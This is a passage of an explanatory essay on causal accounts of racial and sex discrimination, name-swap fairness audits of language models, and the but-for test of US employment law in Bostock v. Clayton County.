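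Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can test for discrimination, but they argue that doing so requires a theory of which perceptions a decision-maker may fairly act on. Someone who reads the callback gap as discrimination, for instance, has made a moral judgement, which most of us would share, that an employer should treat identical résumés identically even if the employer believes the applicants had different chances in life.

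### Race as a bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose that researchers divide race into elements, such as skin colour, dialect, religion, neighbourhood and wealth, and study those. Some of these are much easier to change than others. Researchers can expose a decision-maker to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiment, or look at differences within a group. For example, a city could use a lottery to offer some Black families housing in another neighbourhood, and see how their children do at school.

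Treating race as a bundle of separate parts has the advantage that researchers must say which part they are studying. On this view, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only one part, the name. Kusner and colleagues similarly describe an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower ones. In the lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) describe the idea as only a partial solution to the problem that nobody can manipulate race.

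Weinberger objects that treating race as a bundle of sticks doesn't explain why changing a name tests for racial discrimination. Changing Greg to Todd also changes the name, but we would learn nothing about race from the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names because they indicate race, and calling a name one stick in the bundle doesn't explain how it gives information about the others.

Wealth raises a similar difficulty. Suppose wealth is one of the sticks, and a bank refuses poor applicants of every race. The bank has responded to an element of race, but it has treated poor white people the same way. The bundle theory does not settle whether responding to that stick counts as racial discrimination, so we have to judge that ourselves.

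### Names as signals

Weinberger's own account starts from an example that Kohler-Hausmann used against causal tests. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argued that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on walking would miss the point, because people defer to Royals, not capes. Weinberger agrees that such a test wouldn't explain why Royals have their status. But if we doubted that people deferred to Royals at all, we could dress a commoner in a cape and see whether people stepped aside. The test works because a cape is normally a reliable sign that someone is a Royal.

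In general, let C be a category such as race, S a signal of it such as a name, and Y the outcome. An ordinary intervention on S would cut its connection with C, and the signal would then carry no information about the category. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the experimenter instead sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and compares

Y(S(c′)) with Y(S(c)).

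This has the same form as the natural indirect effect in the Berkeley example, with the signal in place of the choice of department. The applicant's race stays the same, but the name changes to what it would have been if the race had been different, so we learn about an effect of race and not merely of names. Any other signal that gave the employer the same information would do in place of the name.

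Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a gallery could label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offered. Authenticity matters only because our society values it, yet changing a painting's label doesn't change whether it is authentic. Similarly, race can be a social creation without being identical to the signs people use to recognise it.

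The comparison awkwardly implies that, if a signal matters because it is accurate, an employer who rejects a white man after mistaking him for Black has not racially discriminated against him. Weinberger suggests this view and admits that it may be controversial. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite legal scholars who think that such a person is a victim of racial discrimination, because the employer acted on the same social meanings. The applicants in the résumé experiment did not exist and had no race, so on Weinberger's view the experiment shows what the employers would do to real applicants, not that they had already discriminated against anyone.

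Signal manipulation works best when there are few signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and copied her gestures, while a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. This may not show that Clinton's sex hadn't hurt her, because a man in her position might have smiled less, and perhaps the actor should have too. But once we start adjusting every gesture that people interpret differently in men and women, it becomes hard to know where to stop. Weinberger concludes that only some questions about race and sex have a clear causal answer, depending on how many signals we would have to change.

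The account also has to hold some signals of race fixed. The résumé experiment does this with an applicant's qualifications, which give information about race because race affected them. Weinberger acknowledges that this choice is normative, since it assumes that an employer may take qualifications into account. He adds that his method can't show how to separate race from class.

### From a bird that pecks at red to a model of race

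*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep race itself as a cause by treating it as a coarse variable made up of finer ones.

Their example of a coarse cause is the colour red. Suppose a bird trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the card's redness is not a separate event that its scarlet colour caused. But we can still say that the bird pecked because the card was red. This explanation is more useful than saying it pecked because the card was scarlet, since it implies that the bird would have pecked at a crimson card too.

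An abstraction map is a rule that assigns each combination of detailed features to a value of a coarser variable. Here the map assigns scarlet and crimson to "red", and navy and green to "not red". (Mossé and colleagues call the map an alignment, which has nothing to do with AI alignment.) We can use the coarse variable as a cause if the map is causally consistent. This means that we get the same answer whether we change the detailed features and see what happens, or translate the change into coarse terms and use the coarse model. If L stands for the detailed features, H for the coarse variable and τ for the map, then for every combination of features l,

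P(Y = y | do(L = l)) = P(Y = y | do(H = τ(l))).

Two combinations with the same coarse value must therefore have the same effect. The bird's map meets this condition because scarlet and crimson both lead to pecking. If the bird pecked at scarlet but ignored crimson, the equation would not hold, and "What would the bird have done if the card had been red?" would have no single answer.

For the résumé experiment, the detailed features are what the employer reads, and the coarse variable is the applicant's race. If changing the name from Jamal to Greg is enough to change the value of race under the map, and everything else on the résumé stays the same, then consistency requires that

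P(callback | do(race = white)) = P(callback | do(name = Greg)).

The left side is a claim about race, and the right side is something an experimenter can measure. The gap between 6.45 and 9.65 per cent is an effect of race itself to the extent that all the names in each group have the same effect.

This is easier to accept for a fictitious applicant than for a real one. Jamal Jones is a few lines on a page, and only one of them indicates his race. A real Jamal who changed his name to Greg would still be Black, so a map for real people has to include other features. We then need Weinberger's idea, or something like it, to explain why changing the name alone can stand in for changing all those features.

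### How separate levels answer the modularity objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2020 that causal models of race and sex are not modular, because they draw arrows from a category to the things that make it up. Mossé and colleagues avoid those arrows by using two separate models. One contains only detailed features and their effects, and the other contains only race and its effects. A map between the two models represents a constitutive relation, not a causal one.

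Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of Catholicism shows the difference. In the new framework, the detailed model contains features such as attending Mass and believing various doctrines, and the map defines which combinations count as being Catholic. Changing whether a person is Catholic means changing some of those features, so we don't need to imagine a Catholicism separate from all of them. In another version of the paper, Mossé and colleagues use gender as the main example and present the framework as one for protected attributes in general.

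This answers the objection well, but if a feature is part of race, we can no longer ask for the effect of race while holding that feature fixed. Suppose the choice of department is part of what makes up sex at Berkeley. Then the coarse model has no separate route from sex through department to admission, and it no longer makes sense to divide the admissions gap into direct and indirect parts at that level. Anyone who wants to make that division has to leave department out of the map.

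The detailed model also has to be modular. This assumption is reasonable when an experimenter changes the names on a few thousand résumés. But if every Black family in America started to choose names like Greg, employers would soon infer something different from those names, and the old callback rates would no longer apply.

### When two ways of changing race give different answers

A variable can also fail because it is too coarse. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant's name (Greg or Jamal) and university (Harvard or Howard). Howard is a historically Black university, so either feature can suggest the applicant's race.

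Suppose an applicant counts as Black under our map if their name is Jamal, their university is Howard, or both. Suppose also that an employer dislikes Black-sounding names, but the manager who reads the applications went to Howard and likes to help its graduates.

| Résumé | Race under the map | Chance of a callback |
|---|---|---|
| Greg, Harvard | White | 10% |
| Jamal, Harvard | Black | 6% |
| Greg, Howard | Black | 12% |
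| Jamal, Howard | Black | 8% |

There is no single answer to whether Greg from Harvard would have had a worse chance if he had been Black. Changing his name lowers his chance by 4 percentage points, changing his university raises it by 2 points, and changing both lowers it by 2. The three changed résumés have the same value of race but different effects, so the map is not consistent.

We could take an average, weighted by how common each kind of Black applicant is. If 20 per cent of them are like Jamal from Harvard, 30 per cent are like Greg from Howard, and 50 per cent are like Jamal from Howard, their average chance is 8.8 per cent, and being Black appears to be a disadvantage. If the proportions are 10, 60 and 30 per cent, the average is 10.2 per cent, and being Black appears to be a slight advantage, even though the employer behaves identically in both cases. Such an average can describe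 a population, but it is a poor way to judge an individual's complaint.

Alternatively, we can say which change we mean. Someone who thinks the problem is how the employer treats names can compare Greg and Jamal from the same university. That comparison gives a clear answer, a loss of 4 points at either university, but we chose it because we already had a view about what was wrong. The framework at least makes the ambiguity visible as an equation that fails.

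The real experiment may contain some ambiguity of this kind. Résumés with the name Emily got callbacks 7.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for Aisha and 9.6 per cent for Ebony. Changing Emily's name to Aisha would therefore seem to hurt her, while changing it to Ebony would seem to help. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that each name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so chance could produce large differences. They tested four groups of names, divided by race and sex, and only the Black women's names varied more than chance would explain. If that variation is real, "Black" is too coarse a description of what those employers were responding to.

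They used names instead of something like membership of a Black students' association because they thought an affiliation might convey more than race. In terms of abstraction, they wanted a detailed feature that would change the coarse variable and as little else as possible.

### Should we withhold judgement?

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks that ambiguity is one of two reasons to be agnostic about whether race causes anything. He argues that it is reasonable to suspend judgement because the conditions for measuring race's effects so often fail.

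The standard example of an ambiguous cause is total cholesterol. Researchers used to study its effect on heart disease, but it is the sum of one kind that raises the risk and another that lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. The category "Black" may be similarly ambiguous in a study of income, because it covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated, and the descendants of people enslaved in America. Tolbert suggests that finer variables, such as immigration history or family wealth, may have more stable effects. We could learn about those effects while remaining agnostic about race itself.

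His other reason is a lack of overlap between groups. To compare people of different races who are alike in other respects X, researchers need some people of each race at every value of X:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0.

Statisticians call this condition positivity. Suppose that in one town, every family with an income below $20,000 is Black. The town's records then contain no poor white families to compare with the poor Black families, and collecting more data there won't help. Segregation and discrimination tend to produce gaps like this, so the more unequal a society is, the harder it is to measure the effects of race there. Tolbert adds that this is an unusual reason to support reparations, since a more equal society would be easier to study.

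An obvious reply is that researchers shouldn't hold income fixed, because it is an effect of race. Tolbert answers that poverty and exclusion also help to create and maintain racial categories, so the influence runs both ways.

His argument is a useful warning about counterfactual fairness, which usually relies on observational data. If a bank has no white applicants with backgrounds like those of its poorest Black applicants, its estimates for their white counterparts come from the assumed equations, not from data. But the argument doesn't justify agnosticism about every effect of race. In the résumé experiment, each résumé had an even chance of getting either kind of name, so the backgrounds attached to Black-sounding and white-sounding names overlapped. It is still unclear what the names mean to employers, but employers can respond differently to different Black-sounding names and still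 treat most of them worse than white-sounding ones.

### What belongs in the map?

Modelling race as a cause requires deciding which features make up race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of social constructionism, the view that societies create races. Thin constructionism defines a person's race by ancestry and appearance, which matter because society has given them a meaning. Thick constructionism also includes social position, such as where people of that race tend to live, how much money they have and how institutions treat them.

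The choice affects who counts as alike. Suppose an employer rejects everyone from East High, a poor and mostly Black school, and hires everyone from West High, a rich and mostly white one. Jamal is Black, went to East High and gets rejected. We want to know whether the employer responded directly to his race.

| View of race | How school relates to race | Jamal's comparator | What happens to the comparator |
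|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | A separate feature that race may affect | A white applicant from East High | Rejected |
| Thick, with school included | Part of race | A white applicant from West High | Hired |

On the thin view, Jamal is like the white applicant from his own school, and the employer treated them alike. On the thick view, that comparison changes only part of Jamal's race, and the full comparison shows that race made a difference. The decision may still be unfair on both views under Kusner and colleagues' basic definition, because if race affects which school people attend, Jamal's white counterpart would probably have gone to West High even on the thin view. The disagreement is about whether the employer responded to race itself or only to one of its effects, so it matters most to people who think some effects of race are acceptable.

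The same question arises for sex in a case Weinberger discusses, where an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we compare him with a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept, the employer seems to have fired him because of his sex. But the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman. Weinberger thinks which woman is the right comparator depends partly on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and partly on why we object to sex discrimination.

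We can investigate some of this. Sociologists can study which features people in a society use to classify each other, and psychologists can study what people infer from a name or a school. Mossé and colleagues accept that an abstraction map is also open to moral challenge, but they say an advantage of their approach is that everyone can see which assumption is being challenged. This is an improvement on a diagram with a single variable called "race", which two people can accept while meaning different things by the word.

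A thick map also makes ambiguity more likely, because each added feature gives another way to change someone's race. It can make too many decisions depend on race, too. If education is part of race, an employer who requires a nursing degree when hiring nurses is responding directly to race. Hardly anyone would call that discrimination, so a thick constructionist must also explain when acting on race is wrong. A thin constructionist avoids this problem but has to explain what, if anything, is wrong with the employer who rejects everyone from East High.

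## What do tests that swap names or groups in a prompt measure?

Researchers usually test a language model for discrimination the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. They take a prompt, such as a résumé with a request to rate it, change only a name, a pronoun or a stated group, and compare the model's answers. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, present this as a form of counterfactual fairness. They define a model as fair with respect to an attribute if its output stays the same for any two inputs that differ only in that attribute. A chatbot seldom produces the same words twice, so the model passes if its two answers are similar enough in meaning.

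A name-swap test makes a different comparison from Kusner and colleagues' definition, though the two sound alike. Under their definition, a person's counterfactual counterpart might have gone to another school or earned a different income, while the swapped prompt differs only in the name.

### From toxic comments to chatbots

The method is older than chatbots. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance, probably because "gay" appeared unusually often in the training comments that human raters had marked as toxic.

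They called a classifier fair if, for every comment x and every swapped version x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference allowed. They made the swaps from a list of 50 identity terms, and compared several ways of training a fairer classifier. One replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Another adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with the same labels as the originals. The last penalises the classifier during training whenever a comment and its swapped version get different scores. The table shows the average difference in score after a swap, for short non-toxic comments.

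| Training method | Terms used in training | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Strongest penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Adding swapped copies barely helped, and no method did much for terms that were missing from the training list.

Garg and colleagues also noticed that some swaps should change the answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. A classifier that gives both the same score will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. The classifier trained with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and in 27 of them the toxicity depended on which group the comment mentioned.

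Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's own chatbot in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the name might affect its answers to unrelated questions. The researchers replayed the opening messages of real chats under different names, using six models and 66 common tasks. Another language model then judged whether the differences between the answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. For example, a user might ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects under a woman's name and engineering projects under a man's would count as a stereotype.

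Chance alone produces that pattern as often as its reverse, so they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Overall, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of answers. They were most common when users asked for a story, where the rate was over 2 per cent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly between men and women.

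The judging model's ratings agreed closely with human ratings for gender but less closely for race, so the results for race are less certain. Eloundou and colleagues could also replay only the first message of each chat, because a user who got a different reply might have responded differently.

### Four audits from 2026

Contact centres have begun to use language models to assess their staff by answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They altered each transcript in various ways and counted how often the model's yes-or-no answer changed.

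| Change to the transcript | Judgements reversed |
|---|---|
| Agent's name suggests another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| The same, plus cues such as a few Spanish words | 9.7% |
| Agent's name suggests another religion | 6.3% |
| The same, plus cues such as "God bless" | 9.2% |
| Agent's name and pronouns suggest another gender | 6.8% |
| Agent's wording is more or less formal | 7.1% |
| Notes from earlier coaching appear first | 16.4% |

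Models can also reverse a judgement when the transcript hasn't changed, so the researchers ran the original transcripts several times. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed 1.3 per cent of its judgements on unchanged transcripts and 5.4 per cent on altered ones, so the alterations caused most of its reversals on altered transcripts. For DeepSeek R1 the figures were 9.0 and 10.9 per cent, so most of its reversals could be due to chance.

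A high reversal rate is not evidence that a model is biased against any particular group, because the rate counts switches in both directions. If 4 judgements in 100 switch from yes to no when the agent becomes a woman, and another 4 switch from no to yes, the rate is 8 per cent even though women do no worse on average. Those eight agents might still have a complaint, for the same reason that Kusner and colleagues rejected average effects.

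Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, looked at tone instead of decisions. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B 30 requests for career advice, each from eight kinds of user, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and the sentiment of Llama's answers varied more widely across the groups.

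The test used only one answer for each request and kind of user. This is enough to find an average difference across 30 requests, but it can't show whether a particular user would have got a bolder answer on a second try. It is also unclear whether the hedging was unfair, because more cautious advice may suit someone early in a career. A swap that changes a user's age is therefore harder to interpret than one that changes only a name.

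In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman. He showed the models each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped, so that neither gender had better documents overall. In 23,983 choices where being chosen was good for the person, such as for a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. When Rozado deleted the gender field but kept the names, this fell to 54.1 per cent. Where being chosen was bad for the person, such as for a layoff or an eviction, the models chose the man 51.3 per cent of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny, and in the favourable choices they disappeared once he deleted the ethnicity field.

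The models also chose the first-listed candidate in 57.2 per cent of the favourable choices. The order of the documents has no bearing on who deserves promotion, but it affected the choices slightly more than gender did. If an audit had always listed the woman first, some of this effect would have looked like a preference for women.

An audit may find no bias because its test is too insensitive. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) addresses this by first confirming that its three models respond to real differences in résumé quality. It then tries to provoke bias with weaker candidates, less careful instructions, and the kind of "culture fit" language employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models appeared to favour more experienced candidates, but most of this preference came from how the researchers constructed the résumés.

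Other audits should copy the check on quality. It is evidence that the test can detect a large difference between candidates, but weaker evidence that it can detect the small effect of a name.

### Why the results differ

The audits gave the models different tasks, which may explain why their results seem inconsistent. A forced choice, for instance, can magnify a small preference. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.1 to a model's internal score for a résumé, and the model reports scores out of ten as whole numbers. Two equally good résumés, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, will usually get the same rating. But if the model has to pick one, it may pick the woman's every time. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women more equally when rating each résumé separately.

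Results can also depend on the setting described in the prompt, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that four models showed minimal bias in a simple hiring test. When the researchers added realistic details about the company, such as its location and a description of its culture, all four became biased, by up to 11 per cent in favour of interviewing Black candidates, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate. By contrast, in an experiment described in Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, differences of a few percentage points persisted when the researchers changed the instructions, the description of the district and the materials about each candidate.

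*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of 2026, with 24,024 paired applications each, and found that the direction of the racial gap reversed between the older models and the newer ones. The researchers think this is consistent with changes in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training made gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the models and tasks they compared. An audit from 2023 is therefore a poor guide even to the direction of bias in a model in use now.

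### What a swap holds fixed

Swapping names or groups has a big advantage over most counterfactuals about people, because we can observe both outcomes. We can give a model Emily's résumé, then give it the same résumé with Greg's name. If its answers vary by chance, we can run each version a hundred times and compare the results. An auditor can therefore find out whether a particular model would have treated a particular résumé differently under another name, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan could not identify which employers had discriminated.

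The swap also avoids part of the philosophical dispute because, as Garg and colleagues point out, it changes words in a text and not anybody's identity. Nobody disputes that an auditor can replace "Emily" with "Greg", or that the result is still the same résumé. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether race can be manipulated, or whether someone of another race would be a different person.

Names can signal class, age and religion as well as race and sex. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues illustrate their gender test with a swap from "Michael" to "Priya", which also suggests a different ethnicity. If the model reverses its judgement after that swap, we don't know which signal caused the reversal. Stating the attribute outright avoids this ambiguity, but few people state their gender on a real résumé.

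The larger limitation is that the rest of the text stays as the original person wrote it. In the red-car example, suppose a test changed only the entry for race. The insurer with counterfactually unfair prices would pass and the insurer with fair prices would fail, because the test would leave each driver's taste in cars unchanged.

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose Emily writes that she "helped with" a project, and her résumé shows two years of part-time work. Suppose also that, as a man with the same background variables, she would have written "led" and worked full time.

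| Version | Name | Wording | Work history | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Emily | "helped with" | Part-time | 6 |
| Swap | Greg | "helped with" | Part-time | 6 |
| Counterpart | Greg | "led" | Full-time | 8 |

The swap test finds no difference, yet Emily's sex has lowered her score by two points. An employer could reply that it is not responsible for how she describes herself or for the hours she worked. That may be right, but it is a moral claim about which effects of sex are acceptable, like the claim that Berkeley was not responsible for where women applied. Anyone who treats a passed swap test as proof of fairness assumes that every effect of sex on the rest of the text is acceptable.

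The contact-centre audit comes slightly closer to a full counterpart by changing how the agent speaks as well as the agent's name. This raised the reversal rate for ethnicity from 6.0 to 9.7 per cent. Making the agent's lines more or less formal produced a rate of only 7.1 per cent, so the increase is probably not due only to altering more of the transcript. But the researchers had to decide how a Hispanic agent would talk, and a few Spanish words may be closer to a stereotype than to what a real agent would say. To write the whole counterpart, they would need a causal model of how people come to speak and write as they do.

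### When the answer should change

A user might ask a chatbot, "My haemoglobin is 12.5 grams per decilitre. Am I anaemic?" Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 in men and below 12 in women who are not pregnant. The chatbot should therefore tell a man that he may be anaemic and a woman that her result is in the normal range. A model that gives both the same answer passes a swap test but misinforms one of them.

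Suppose a manager asks for a reference letter for Emily, an analyst who "worked for me for three years and never missed a deadline". If we change the name to Greg, only the name and pronouns in the letter should change. If the model praises Emily's warmth and Greg's leadership, it has added a difference between them that the manager didn't describe.

A rule that separates these cases is hard to find. Letting the model use sex whenever this makes its answers more accurate could still favor Greg over Emily. If men with Emily's record have more often gone on to senior jobs, the model could predict a better career for Greg and write him a stronger letter. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, am I Being Fair?*, call this deductive stereotyping: the model applies a statistic about a population to one person and reaches a conclusion that is logically coherent but socially biased.

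But we can't simply forbid using group statistics, because the thresholds for anaemia are based on typical haemoglobin levels in healthy men and healthy women.

Cotta and Maddison (2024) suggest a better, causal rule in passing when they discuss clinical notes in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*. They think a patient's social history, such as being unemployed, should not influence a diagnosis unless there is strong evidence that it directly causes the condition. By the same rule, a model could consider sex when it interprets a haemoglobin result, because sex affects how much haemoglobin a healthy body has, but not when it judges whether Emily, who met all her deadlines, is reliable. But the rule has the same weakness as the one that let an employer reject a salesman for his accent. If Emily were applying for a sales job and customers were prejudiced against women,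 the rule would let the model write her a weaker letter, because her sex would affect her sales.

So the rule needs a second condition. An attribute may change the answer if it changes what the facts in the prompt imply and the effect does not come from other people's prejudice. Even this rule needs an exception, because a woman who asks whether a city is safe to visit alone may well want to hear about harassment there. The travel advice seems different from the weaker letter because it helps her deal with other people's prejudice, while the letter would put her at a disadvantage because of it. No causal model contains that distinction, so the test's designer has to supply it.

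The right answer also depends on whether the prompt states the user's sex or only gives a name. Eloundou and colleagues note that nobody can reliably infer such attributes from a name. If the prompt gives only the name Emily or Greg, the best reply to the haemoglobin question includes the thresholds for both sexes. A good model would therefore pass the test when an auditor swaps names, but give different answers when the auditor swaps the user's stated sex.

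### Swapping as a remedy

Developers can also use swaps to try to remove unfairness, by training a model on swapped examples, although this barely helped Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier. Cotta and Maddison accept that this approach works in theory if the developer has unlimited data and each swapped example is what the person would really have written. They object mainly to swapping when the model makes a decision, which is often the only option for a company that uses someone else's model and can't retrain it.

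The company could toss a coin to choose a gender for each application. If the chosen gender is not the applicant's own, a language model rewrites the application as a person of that gender might have written it. The company then judges the resulting application. This doesn't protect each individual, even though it seems to make the applicant's real gender irrelevant.

To see why, suppose applications are either strong or weak, the company accepts only strong ones, and there are four equally common kinds of people.

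| Kind of person | Application if a woman | Application if a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | Strong |
| 2 | Strong | Weak |
| 3 | Weak | Strong |
| 4 | Weak | Weak |

A woman of kind 2 has sent a strong application. Half the time, the coin flip leaves it unchanged and the company accepts her. The other half of the time, the language model writes a man's version. The model can't infer from a strong application whether she is of kind 1 or kind 2, so the man's version is strong in half of those cases. Her chance of acceptance is therefore 50 + 25 = 75 per cent.

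If she had been a man, she would have sent a weak application. If the coin toss left it unchanged, the company would reject it. If the language model rewrote it as a woman's, the new version would be strong half the time, because men of kinds 2 and 4 both write weak applications. Her overall chance of acceptance would be 25 per cent. Across the whole population, men and women each have a 50 per cent chance, so the procedure is fair on average, but her own chance depends heavily on her gender.

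Cotta and Maddison propose a more modest requirement, which they call stratified invariance. It uses an additional measurement S, which gives some information about the person's background variables. Writing Z for the attribute and Ŷ(z) for the decision when Z is z, they require that

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

for every decision y, every value s, and every pair of values z and z′.

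If S contains no information, this requires only that the attribute has no effect on average, a claim on the second level of Pearl's ladder. If S reveals which of the four kinds a person is, the language model has the information that a man's version of the woman's application would be weak. Her chance is then 50 per cent whether she is a woman or a man, so the procedure is fair to her as an individual. The more informative S is, the closer the requirement comes to fairness for each individual rather than on average.

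An auditor can check stratified invariance from ordinary records if S accounts for everything that would otherwise link the attribute to the decision. The auditor then tests whether decisions are independent of the attribute among people with the same S. This test is the same as demographic parity when no S is needed, and the same as equalized odds when S is the true outcome.

To put the idea into practice, Cotta and Maddison have a language model remove the attribute from a text, add a randomly chosen value, and then make its decision. They usually repeat this several times and take the majority answer. They tested three models on nine combinations of task and attribute, such as guessing from a biography whether somebody is a nurse or a surgeon without relying on gender. The method reduced bias in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for the best alternative, an instruction to avoid bias. Predictive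 performance fell only slightly on average. They also ran a test with artificial texts, where they knew all the background variables. When S included more of these variables, people who differed only in the attribute generally got the same answer more often, but some still got different answers.

They say their strongest assumption is that the language model can write what a person would have written if the attribute had a different value. Training data rarely contain both versions, since each person writes only one. The model has to predict the other, and its predictions may reflect stereotypes. If it changes every "helped with" to "led" when it rewrites a woman's application as a man's, the company's decisions will depend on how the model portrays men's writing.

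## What do the law and AI developers' rules mean by equal treatment?

American employment law has its own counterfactual test of equal treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against any individual "because of" that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that "because of" calls for a but-for test. Sex is a cause of a dismissal if the employer would have kept the employee if the employee had been of a different sex. To apply the test, the Court wrote, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

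That test closely resembles counterfactual fairness, but the two let different things change along with the protected attribute, so a decision can pass one and fail the other. The two sides in the case disagreed even about what it means to change one thing.

### The man attracted to men

The Court decided three cases together. Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. The Court ruled six to three that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. It accepted for the sake of argument that "sex" means only the biological distinction between male and female, so the ruling doesn't depend on a broader definition of sex.

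Suppose an employer dismisses every gay employee and nobody else.

| Employee | Attracted to | Attracted to the same sex? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Dismiss |
| Woman | Men | No | Keep |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Dismiss |

The employee in the first row complains. If we change his sex and hold "attracted to men" fixed, we get the second row, where the employer keeps the employee. If we change his sex and hold "attracted to the same sex" fixed, we get the third row, where the outcome is the same as in the first.

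The two descriptions contain the same information. Let S be an employee's sex, T the sex they are attracted to, and R the answer to whether S and T are the same. Anyone who knows S and T can work out R, and anyone who knows S and R can work out T. The employer's rule can be written with S and T as "dismiss if S = T", where sex matters, or with R as "dismiss if R is yes", which doesn't mention sex. Each side could therefore accuse the other of changing two things. The employers complained that the first comparison changes the man's sexual orientation as well as his sex, but their own comparison changes both his sex and the sex he is attracted to.

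The Supreme Court chose the first comparison. It replied to the employers that sex need not be the only or main cause of a dismissal. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal, both mistakes may be but-for causes of their crash. The employers could answer that sex makes no difference at all in their comparison. Another of the Court's examples answers that objection better. Suppose you open a window because it is cool outside and hot inside. You would also have opened it if it had been warm outside and cold inside, yet nobody denies that the cool air outside was a cause. When we ask what the outside temperature contributed, we hold the inside temperature fixed, not the relation between the two.

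The Court also used an example to show that the employers' method leads to an absurd conclusion. An employer hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries, and he rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic. He could say that she should be compared with a man who also defied the gender roles of the 1950s, by applying to be a secretary. Because he would have rejected that man too, the employers' method implies that this is not sex discrimination.

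So the employers' way of choosing what to hold fixed can't be right in general, but the Court's way may not always be right either. At oral argument, counsel for one of the employers raised the case of a man who uses the women's shower at work. If we change his sex and hold the room fixed, the objection to his being there disappears, so separate showers look like sex discrimination. Most people who accept separate showers would instead compare him with a woman who uses the men's shower, which is the kind of comparison the employers wanted for Bostock.

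### Individuals and groups

The employers also pointed out that they treated men and women equally as groups. The Supreme Court answered that the statute protects individuals. An employer who dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated against both, and one act doesn't offset the other. Kusner and colleagues rejected average effects for the same reason.

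An earlier ruling, in 1978, applied this to a statistic that appeared to be accurate. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The department bore women no ill will, but any particular woman might pay more and still die as early as a man, and the Court held the policy unlawful. The ruling is a strong precedent against what Deng and colleagues call deductive stereotyping, in which a language model applies a fact about a population to one person.

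### Social meanings instead of but-for causes

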